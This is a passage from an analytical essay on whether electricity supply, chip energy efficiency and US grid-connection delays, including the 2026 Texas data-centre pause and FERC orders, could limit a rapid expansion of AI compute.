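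EPRI assumes that each year to 2030, compute grows 4.2-fold (range 3.6 to 4.9), energy efficiency improves by 33–52% and training runs lengthen by only 10–20%. Runs cannot keep getting longer at the old rate, because one that lasted more than about 15 months would be outperformed by a run that started later with better chips and algorithms. Drawing random values from these ranges, EPRI finds that power demand grows 2.6-fold a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. At these rates, the largest run would go from needing about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

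In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic anticipated even faster growth, with a single training run using a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. No site on Epoch AI's list of the largest planned data centres would be big enough for the 5 GW run, so Anthropic would have to link several sites or do the run much later than planned.

The weakest part of EPRI's forecast is its assumption about how fast training compute will grow. Ho observed that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the old trend may already have ended. If training compute only doubled each year, and efficiency and run length increased at the middle of EPRI's ranges, the power needed for the largest training run would grow by a little over 20% a year. EPRI also does not model whether anyone could supply the power, and it considers the high end of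 its range less achievable.

### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need at least 50 GW in 2028 is based partly on outside forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 56 GW for American AI, not counting cooling, and the think tank RAND forecast 117 GW for AI worldwide. Anthropic also calculates that if four or five American companies each need 5 GW for their largest training run, they would need 20–25 GW for training, and running the models for users may take at least as much. Anthropic published its estimate in a paper urging the government to speed up permits and grid connections, which would help its business.

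EPRI projects that the United States will reach a similar total, but two years later. It compares four ways of projecting AI's worldwide capacity to 2030, each starting from 10 GW, and assigns half of each result to the United States. Extending the growth in installed chips gives 120 GW, and assuming a rapid expansion of chip production gives 140 GW. Worldwide capacity reaches 100 GW if the largest cloud companies' investment keeps growing by 40% a year, and 60 GW if it grows by only 5% a year.

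| Forecast | What it covers | Year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI in the United States | 2028 | at least 50 GW |
| RAND, cited by Anthropic | AI worldwide | 2028 | 117 GW |
| EPRI | AI in the United States | 2030 | 30–70 GW |
| EPRI | AI worldwide | 2030 | 60–140 GW |
| IEA, reported by Tom's Hardware | All data centres worldwide | 2030 | 240 GW |

The IEA expects that about 75% of the 120 GW that companies add by 2030, or about 90 GW, will serve AI. Adding this to Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW would bring AI's total to roughly 120 GW, in the upper half of EPRI's range.

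The IEA's forecast implies that growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres will slow sharply. Their consumption rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that it will triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. One reason for the slowdown is that the IEA expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back construction. Asianet Newsable quotes the agency as saying these bottlenecks "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption".

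So the IEA is forecasting what companies will manage to build, which may be much less than they want. A low forecast may reflect the shortage described in premises 3 and 4 rather than low demand for power from AI.

### The case that demand will fall short

Forecasts of computers' electricity use have been far too high before. Lovins recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Top officials believed the claim, and companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. In 2024, after two years of excitement about AI, data centres still used only about 4.5% of American electricity.

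Lovins fears a repeat because AI's electricity use is the demand for AI services times the electricity used per unit of service, so errors in the two estimates multiply. He also thinks many proposed data centres will never be built, and notes that credit-rating agencies warned in 2024 that utilities might build too much. He thinks the excess could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

AI's power demand has grown faster since he wrote than his account would suggest. He cites an estimate that AI would use 11% of the power consumed by the world's data centres in 2025, but Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for AI is about a quarter of the IEA's 120 GW for all data centres. The first is a share of use and the second a share of capacity, so they are not strictly comparable. Part of the boom has also moved beyond proposals. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites, partly by satellite, and Asianet Newsable reports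 that their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026, with about 50 GW expected once they are complete.

EPRI's slowest case, in which investment grows by 5% a year, also looks too low for the near term. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Investment could still crash before 2030, since companies could cut it quickly if customers stopped paying for AI.

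But a crash would be weak evidence that electricity will stall an intelligence explosion, because AI companies would find it easier to get power if utilities and investors had built too much. Lovins also focuses mostly on demand from paying customers. During an intelligence explosion, much of the demand would come from AI research itself. A company that expected another gigawatt to speed up its research would seek it even in a weak market, if it could still raise the money.

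### Ten and a hundred times the compute

If computation per watt, utilisation and overhead stay the same, power demand grows in proportion to compute. From a base of 30 GW, ten times the compute would need 300 GW and a hundred times would need 3,000 GW.

The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity, according to EPRI. China had roughly 3,300 GW at the end of 2024, after adding more than 400 GW that year by Anthropic's count. A tenfold increase in the world's AI compute would require nearly a quarter of American capacity, or about three quarters of what China added in 2024. A hundredfold increase would require more than twice American capacity, or about nine tenths of China's.

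Those comparisons make the demand look easier to meet than it would be, because power plants do not run at full output all the time, and much of China's new capacity is solar and wind. Running 3,000 GW of data centres continuously for a year would use about 26,000 TWh. The world used 28,200 TWh in 2025, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

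Most countries could not supply even the electricity AI uses today. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 25% of power generation in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Growth on this scale would have to happen mainly in the United States and China, or be spread across many countries.

More efficient chips would reduce all these figures, and several years of improvements would reduce them a lot. But an intelligence explosion that took one year would have to run mostly on chips that already exist or are about to enter production.

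### What one developer would need

An intelligence explosion could begin at a single company, so anyone who argues that electricity would stall it has to show that no leading developer could get enough power. That is much harder than showing that the world could not power a hundred times as much AI.

No developer publishes its total power use, but Epoch AI's data allow a rough minimum estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic is the only listed user of the New Carlisle campus, two other Amazon sites and xAI's older Colossus 1. By autumn 2026, these four sites should have had the computing capacity of about 1.8 million H100 chips, a little less than half of it at New Carlisle. If the other three use as much power per unit of compute as New Carlisle, the four together have about 2 GW. Anthropic also shares other sites, so its total is higher.

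At constant efficiency, a company using 2 GW would need 20 GW for ten times the compute and 200 GW for a hundred times. Twenty gigawatts is about 1.5% of American generating capacity and less than half of what Anthropic expected the whole American AI industry to need in 2028. Two hundred gigawatts is about 15% of American capacity, and no forecast for 2030 has one company getting close to that much. Electricity is therefore a much more serious obstacle to an explosion that needs a hundredfold increase in compute, as Burtsev assumes for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, than to one that needs a tenfold increase.

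A developer could also add computing power without new power plants by taking over chips that other companies already run. Anthropic's 2 GW is about a fifteenth of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Obtaining a tenth of the rest would more than double its compute, a larger gain than it could get by turning away all its customers. It is hard to imagine Anthropic getting most of the rest unless a government ordered it, since rivals would want to keep their chips for the same reasons.

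Competition from rivals also makes new power harder to get, which is the main reason the world's total demand matters to a single developer. Five companies that each wanted 20 GW would need 100 GW in total, and they would order from the same manufacturers and apply to many of the same utilities.

The speed of growth is the other difficulty. If a leading developer's electrical power grew as fast as the record for the largest site, doubling every ten months, it would increase tenfold in a little under three years. A tenfold increase in one year would require doubling about every three and a half months.

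## Computation per watt: its growth and its limits

The power needs calculated so far for ten and a hundred times the compute are based on constant chip efficiency. Whether premise 2 holds depends on how much newer chips would reduce those needs.

### How fast efficiency has grown

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, or grown about 55% a year. This pattern became known as Koomey's law. For much of that time, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage whenever they shrank it, so a chip could hold more transistors without drawing more power. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Koomey later put the doubling time since 2000 at about 2.6 years, or roughly 31% growth a year.

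AI chips have improved somewhat faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency has doubled about every two years among leading GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and TPUs, which Google designs for itself.

Epoch AI gives no margin of error for the 40%. Its hardware database now covers more than 180 chips, but their speeds come mainly from manufacturers' datasheets, not from tests. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on 43 chips and 32-bit numbers, gave a doubling time of 3.0 years (range 2.7 to 3.3), which is only 26% growth a year.

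Two other datasets give similar or higher rates. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI-generated content, finds that the energy Nvidia's chips need for a 16-bit operation fell by about 31% a year, so computation per watt rose by 45% a year. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report a 29-fold gain in eight years, or about half that counting only 16-bit arithmetic.

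| Source | What it compares | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 43 chips, 32-bit numbers | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | 40% |
| Jouppi and colleagues | Google's chips, 16-bit numbers | 40% |
| Jouppi and colleagues | Google's chips, counting the move to 8-bit | 53% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Nvidia's chips, 16-bit numbers | 45% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Nvidia's chips, fewest bits each one supports | 72% |

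So 40% is a reasonable central figure for a fixed number format, but progress is uneven. Google's 2023 chip was only 6% more efficient than its 2021 chip. Its 2025 chip was 5.6 times as efficient as the 2023 chip, or 2.8 times in 16-bit arithmetic. Lovins's estimate that technical efficiency improves fourfold a year is far above any of these rates, so most of that improvement would have to come from better software.

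### Where the gains come from

A chip uses energy to switch transistors and to move data between its memory and the circuits that calculate. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch. Manufacturers can still shrink them, but each reduction in size now saves less energy than it did when voltages were falling too.

Lower-precision arithmetic has been a large source of gains. A chip needs smaller circuits to multiply 8-bit numbers than 16-bit ones, and it moves half as many bits. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding well, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8, and for some work to 4. Only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, consider further gains of this kind implausible. They find that a popular measure of GPU progress is almost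 twice as high as their own because it mixes number formats.

Specialised circuits gave another large gain. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in one operation instead of handling each multiplication separately. *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on a 2016 chip, 1.28 on a 2020 chip and 0.44 on a 2024 chip. Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years, or 82% a year, and 2.9-fold in the next four, or 31% a year. Designers can still refine tensor cores, but the gain from introducing them can't be repeated.

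Moving less data is probably the most repeatable of the other improvements. Engineers can put more memory on the chip, stack memory beside it and build faster links between chips. Much room for improvement remains because arithmetic has sped up more than memory access. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the speed at which chips read from their main memory took more than three years to double.

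Better cooling can contribute much less. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts the extra power for cooling and other building systems at 25% for the company's Blackwell generation and 10% for its successor, Rubin. Eliminating the remaining 10% would cut total power by only 9%. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* points out that the major AI laboratories started out in modern data centres, so they never had the large savings that came from leaving inefficient server rooms.

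### Rubin and its predecessors

Nvidia put Rubin into production in 2026. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares it with the GB200, a Blackwell system. Each Rubin chip draws up to 2,300 watts, while Blackwell chips draw 1,000 to 1,400. The per-watt figures below assume 1,200 watts for the GB200.

| Measure | Rubin as a multiple of GB200 |
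|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.6 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.8 |
| Maximum power per chip | 1.9 |
| 16-bit operations per watt | 0.83 |
| 8-bit operations per watt | 1.8 |

At full power, Rubin does slightly less 16-bit computation per watt than the chip it replaces. Nvidia doubled the width of the circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but left the 16-bit circuits unchanged, because it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats. The 8-bit comparison is fairer, since Epoch AI understands that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference.

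gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis data, gives the same 8-bit gain of about 83% for Rubin, and 47% for the step from Hopper, the 2022 generation that includes the H100, to Blackwell. Together they make a 2.7-fold gain in about four years, or 28% a year. Rubin also has a setting of 1,800 watts that Nvidia considers the most efficient. If it lost no speed at that setting, the rate would be 36%. Nvidia's recent chips have therefore improved a little more slowly than Epoch AI's trend, once the number format is held constant.

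### The tenfold claim

Nvidia advertises a much larger improvement, saying that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens (words or parts of words) per megawatt as the GB200. The claim is for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, and Nvidia notes that the figures may change.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read a large part of the model from memory. Writing therefore depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth and links between chips that are twice as fast. If users want answers faster than an older system can comfortably deliver, that system can serve only a few of them at once, and a moderately faster one may serve many times more. The advantage shrinks if users accept slower answers.

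Some of the advertised speed may also be unreachable. Nvidia lists 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, but only 35 quadrillion for training. The higher figure depends on skipping zeros in the data, so the speed achieved varies with the task. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the method will work well and think the figure could be "purely marketing".

Nvidia's claim for training is far more modest. It projects that Rubin could train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 would need. Each Rubin GPU draws up to 1.9 times as much power, so the gain per watt is about twofold, close to the 8-bit comparison. The gap between claimed throughput and arithmetic gains was even wider in the previous generation. Nvidia cites up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt for Blackwell over Hopper on the model DeepSeek-R1, including software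 improvements, while 8-bit arithmetic per watt rose 47%.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. During an intelligence explosion, this faster progress in running models would help a company run more AI researchers on the same power. It would help less with the researchers' experiments, which include a lot of training.

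### From the chip to the building

Even a true doubling of a chip's efficiency does not double what a data centre can compute, because GPUs use only about 40% of its power. In Epoch AI's breakdown, based largely on the GB200, a server at peak uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the computing equipment uses 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility uses 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. Multiplying these ratios, the facility uses 2.44 times as much power as the GPUs. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts the GPUs' share higher, at 50–60%, for the largest cloud data centres.

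If GPUs needed half as much power per operation and the other computing equipment did not improve, the facility's total power draw for each watt the GPUs originally used would fall from 2.44 watts to 1.4 × (0.5 + 0.53 + 0.21), or about 1.74 watts. The facility could then do 1.4 times as much computation on the same supply, rather than twice as much. This is a pessimistic case because, in practice, the other equipment improves too.

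Operators can also make chips more efficient by running them more slowly. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's highest power setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less, and that several large companies already run their GPUs below full power. Nvidia claims that a 500 MW site could fit up to 30% more GPUs this way. A company with plenty of chips and too little power would certainly do this, but it would get the efficiency gain only once.

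Nvidia's figures for whole sites may be optimistic. Nvidia plans on 40,000 Rubin GPUs for every 100 MW, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its supporting equipment. If each GPU drew its full 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would be left for other processors, networking and cooling. The GPUs would presumably run well below full power, yet Nvidia calculates a site's computation as if every GPU ran at its peak speed.

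### Five years on the same power, and a hundredfold in two

A company with a fixed power supply could increase its compute by replacing its chips as better ones came out. If computation per watt grew 40% a year, the company would have 1.4^5, or about 5.4, times as much compute after five years. At 28% a year, the rate over Nvidia's last two generations, it would have 3.4 times as much. These figures assume that the company replaces every chip and that the rest of the data centre improves at the same rate. Many older sites would also need rebuilding. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) describes how Hopper systems went mainly into air-cooled buildings, while Rubin completes Nvidia's move to liquid cooling.

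A gain of 5.4 times would be valuable and require no new grid connection, but it would come too late for an intelligence explosion that needed much more compute within a year or two. If compute rises by a factor of G over T years, the power it needs rises by a factor of G/1.4^T. For a hundredfold increase in two years, that is 100/1.96, or about 51 times. A developer with 2 GW would then need about 102 GW, compared with 200 GW without better chips.

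| Increase in compute | Over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.1 times the power | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| 100 times | 71 times the power | 51 | 19 | 3.5 |

The table assumes that all the chips in use at the end are the newest type. Any older chips would raise the power needed. Efficiency gains alone would take nearly 14 years to increase compute a hundredfold. To do so in two years, efficiency would have to improve tenfold each year.

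Premise 2 is therefore sound for any explosion that needs a large increase in compute within a few years, but weak for a slow one, because a tenfold increase spread over ten years would need less power than compute uses today. In the current boom, compute is growing faster than efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With efficiency improving 40% a year, the power those chips need has grown about 1.8-fold a year.

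### How far efficiency can go

Physics allows much more computation per watt than today's chips achieve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which its researchers describe as a rough note, cites an Epoch AI estimate that CMOS, the technology used in nearly all chips today, has room for about a 200-fold improvement. If computation per watt grew 40% a year, that would take about 16 years. Forethought wrote in March 2025, so newer chips have already achieved a little of this improvement.

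Even technologies beyond CMOS face a more fundamental limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, so efficiency could improve about three-million-fold, which would take about 44 years at 40% a year.

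Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Reversible computers, which would keep enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy per operation than the limit, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Even without them, Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by a total of about six orders of magnitude, compared with about twelve for software.

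Estimates of how much the human brain computes vary too widely to show whether huge gains in efficiency are practical. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) estimates that the brain performs about 10^18 operations per second, or 4 × 10^16 per watt, which would make it roughly 5,000 times as efficient as Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10^15 per second, which would make the brain only about five times as efficient as Rubin.

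According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), the US Department of Energy aims to improve the energy efficiency of microelectronics 100-fold in ten years and 1,000-fold in twenty. The ten-year target requires gains of 58% a year. The twenty-year target requires an average of 41% a year, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's trend.

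None of these limits would stop efficiency from improving during the next few years. The 200-fold limit for CMOS would start to matter if AI made chip efficiency improve much faster. Compute could grow a hundredfold in two years on a fixed supply of electricity if efficiency rose tenfold a year, but at that rate CMOS would reach its limit in about 28 months.

### Chips designed by AI

AI could speed up chip improvement by finding better circuit layouts, materials or number formats. Chip companies already use much faster design tools than they once did. Nvidia claims up to 15-fold faster iterations on critical parts of a design, and says that preparing the masks used to print a chip can take one night instead of two weeks. These are a vendor's claims about software that runs on its own GPUs, but AI designers could plausibly speed up design further.

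The delay comes largely from the rest of the process. Jouppi and colleagues put the time to design, fabricate and deploy an AI chip at two to three years. Saving two weeks on masks barely shortens that, and a chip has to go through the same long series of factory steps however quickly it was designed. If AI took over chip design tomorrow, the new chips would probably not be available in large numbers for more than a year.

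After that, the rate could rise. If AI doubled the pace, computation per watt would grow 96% in one year instead of two. A hundredfold increase in compute over two years would then need 26 times the power instead of 51. That would save a lot of power but leave most of the problem unsolved, and a two-year explosion might be over before the better chips arrived.

AI could get some gains sooner by changing how software uses existing chips. Rubin does twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so a reliable way to train models with 4-bit numbers could nearly double training per watt without new hardware. Improvements of this sort might take weeks, but they run out because there are few bits left to remove.

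### Whether cheaper computation raises total use

More efficient chips do not necessarily reduce electricity use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect and measure it as a percentage of the expected saving. When it exceeds 100%, as in Jevons's example, total consumption rises.

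So far, AI's electricity use has also grown despite gains in efficiency. AI servers used 2 TWh in 2017 and 40 TWh in 2023, according to Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025*. If efficiency improved by 40% a year over that period, computation grew about 150-fold. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) explains that larger models and the customers they attract have added more energy use than better hardware and software have saved. Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, told Axios that he expects AI's total energy use to keep growing.

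This does not show how much efficiency contributed to the growth. Companies would have bought many more chips after the success of ChatGPT even if efficiency had not improved. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how demand responds to the cost of computation.

A laboratory that cannot get enough power will use its whole supply however efficient its chips are. More efficient chips give it more computation from that supply, but they also make another gigawatt more useful, so the laboratory has at least as much reason as before to apply for a larger grid connection.

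## Why connecting a data centre to the grid takes years

A laboratory that wants to draw another gigawatt from the public grid needs the utility's agreement and, in most places, new equipment to carry the power. Premise 3 is that the grid cannot supply this power in time for an intelligence explosion. The United States is the best place to test the premise because many of the largest AI sites are there and its waiting lists for grid connections are well documented.

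### From application to first power

A company that wants to connect a 500 MW data centre applies to the local utility or to the regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network. The application gives the site, the maximum power the data centre will draw and the date the company wants power. The company usually also has to show that it controls the land and provide financial security. In Texas, most large loads had to post $50,000 of security per megawatt by July 2026 to enter a new study process, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), which would be $25 million for a 500 MW data centre.

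Engineers then run a load-flow study, in which they add the data centre to a computer model of the network and calculate how much power each line and transformer would carry at peak demand. Electricity flows along every available path, so a new customer in one county can overload a line in another. The engineers usually repeat the calculation with a large line or power plant out of service, because the grid has to keep working when something fails.

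They also need to know how the data centre will respond to a disturbance. If the voltage dips briefly and the whole site switches to its backup supply, the grid suddenly loses a load more than half the size of San Diego's. After an incident in July 2026, PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed rules to keep large computing sites connected through such dips, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

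If the study finds overloads, the utility works out which upgrades would fix them and how much those upgrades would cost, and the company then decides whether to go ahead. Utilities have often spread the cost of network upgrades across all their customers, but a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes large customers cover most of the cost of the upgrades they need (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*).

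The study results can change while the company waits. Each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will be built, along with their grid upgrades, so when one withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had begun operating. Many operators now study projects in groups, which makes the results less sensitive to any one withdrawal.

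After the two sides sign an agreement, the utility can order equipment. The data centre needs a substation with transformers, which lower the voltage, and switchgear, the heavy switches and circuit breakers that cut off a fault. Horton says the largest transformers take five years or more to deliver, which would make this the longest step in the whole process. A developer that bought one early, or a utility with a spare, can skip most of that wait. Crews then build the substation and any new lines. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that skilled workers are scarce as well. Finally, the utility tests the equipment and switches on the supply, often in stages.

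Some of these steps can happen in parallel. A company can order transformers and start building during the study, though it could lose the money if the connection is refused. An AI developer that expected an intelligence explosion would probably take that risk.

### Power plants, large loads and transmission lines

Power plants queue for permission to feed the grid, large loads such as data centres queue for permission to draw from it, and new transmission lines go through their own planning process. News reports about "the queue" often conflate these three waits.

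| Project | Typical duration in the United States |
|---|---|
| Power plant | About 5 years from application to operation |
| Large load | 1–2 years if all goes well, often longer |
| Major transmission line | 5–15 years to plan, permit and build |

The most reliable figures are for power plants. Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that finished in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). These medians exclude projects that developers abandoned. They also describe plants whose developers applied around 2021, so they may be a poor guide to the wait for a plant whose developer applies today.

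The backlog of proposed power plants and storage has been shrinking. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which compiles the standard national data, counted nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi counted 1,919 GW in June 2026. S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) gives 1,740 GW for the same month, presumably because it tracks fewer utilities. Several grid operators signed a record volume of connection agreements in 2025, but the median time from application to agreement was still well over three years, and most construction could not start until after the agreement.

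The wait for large loads is much less well documented. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh says that companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, but that getting it can take much longer. She expects 50–60% of data centre projects to take longer than the one to two years companies hope for. Her estimate is one insurer's judgement, and it implies that the other 40–50% will be roughly on time.

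The table's range for transmission comes from the IEA's *Electricity Grids and Secure Energy Transitions* (2023) and covers new grid infrastructure in general. A long line may cross hundreds of properties and several jurisdictions, and a single landowner or agency can hold it up. In a survey cited by Works in Progress, transmission construction was the most common cause of delay reported by power plant developers.

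A data centre doesn't have to wait in the power plant queue. If existing plants and lines have spare capacity, it needs only its own study and substation. But spare capacity is running out in some places. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally won't connect customers they cannot reliably serve, so a shortage of power plants lengthens the wait for data centres rather than causing blackouts.

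PJM is the clearest case. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available in a future year, and in 2025 it could not buy enough capacity to meet the demand it expected. The cost of an auction had already jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centres. The bills have also made this a political problem. *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026) reports that in November 2026 consumer advocates asked federal regulators to stop PJM from holding its December auction because data centres could push up prices.

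### Requests for data centres that nobody will build

Connection queues overstate demand because applying costs little compared with building a data centre. A developer that wants one 500 MW site may apply in five places and keep the one with the best offer. The queue then includes 2.5 GW of demand, though the developer needs only 500 MW. Others apply before they have a customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a connection.

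Of the power plant capacity that developers asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% drop out even after signing a connection agreement.

Texas has the most dramatic figures for large loads. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, had 63 GW of large loads in its queue at the end of 2024 (McEntush 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*). By October 2025 it had 143.5 GW of data centres alone. The whole queue reached 438 GW in June 2026 (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) and 474 GW by August. The highest demand ERCOT has ever served is 91 GW (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

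Data centres make up about 90% of the 474 GW, or roughly 427 GW. That is 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. It is also far more than the IEA expects for data centres of every kind worldwide in 2030, so most of it cannot be real. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

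Phantom requests still delay real projects. Engineers have to study each one, and any grid upgrade it seems to need affects the study results for every project behind it in the queue. Longer waits also give developers more reason to apply early and in several places, which makes the waits even longer. The size of a queue is therefore weak evidence for premise 3, and the time that finished projects spent waiting is much better evidence.

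### The Texas pause

In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a plan for ERCOT to study large loads together in batches, starting with a group called Batch Zero. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre in the queue and to approve no more connections until they had finished. ERCOT halted Batch Zero. The order covers data centres of all sizes, but may not apply to those outside ERCOT's territory or those that make all their own power and never connect to its grid (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026).

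Part of the problem was that the state knew very little about the projects. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier survey about their water and power use, according to *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs, 2026). *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (La Nación) reports that 93% of 465 projects had responded to the audit by early November. More than 1,800 projects were in the queue when the pause began, about 90% of them data centres. The audit's total of 465 suggests either that many of those entries were duplicates or that the audit had a narrower scope.

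In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. State regulators resumed reviewing environmental permits in mid-November, and one of the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

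An environmental permit does not give a project a grid connection, though, and under the August order new connections must wait until the audit ends. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that in early December ERCOT still planned to finish the audit by the 10th and present the findings to the Public Utility Commission on the 17th. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has pledged a moratorium of her own. A developer that posted its security in July could easily wait a year for a study that was supposed to begin that summer.

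Projects already under way fared better. Kern reports that six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, about 618 MW, were ready by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause.

### Federal rules

In most of the United States, the rules for connecting a large load vary by utility. On 23 October 2025, the Department of Energy told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to write national rules for "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connections, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

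FERC has not yet written national rules for connecting large loads. On 18 June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority, which do not include ERCOT, to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026), the orders change no rules by themselves. They cover five issues: how operators study applications, who pays for upgrades, how to treat data centres beside power plants, what to offer customers that can cut their power use, and whether to study new plants together with the loads they would serve. FERC left the Energy Department's original proposal open, so national rules may still follow.

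The grid operators replied to FERC's large-load orders in November. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that their proposals use similar tools, such as deposits, minimum sizes and flexible service, but differ by region on costs, interruptions and whether a project must supply its own power.

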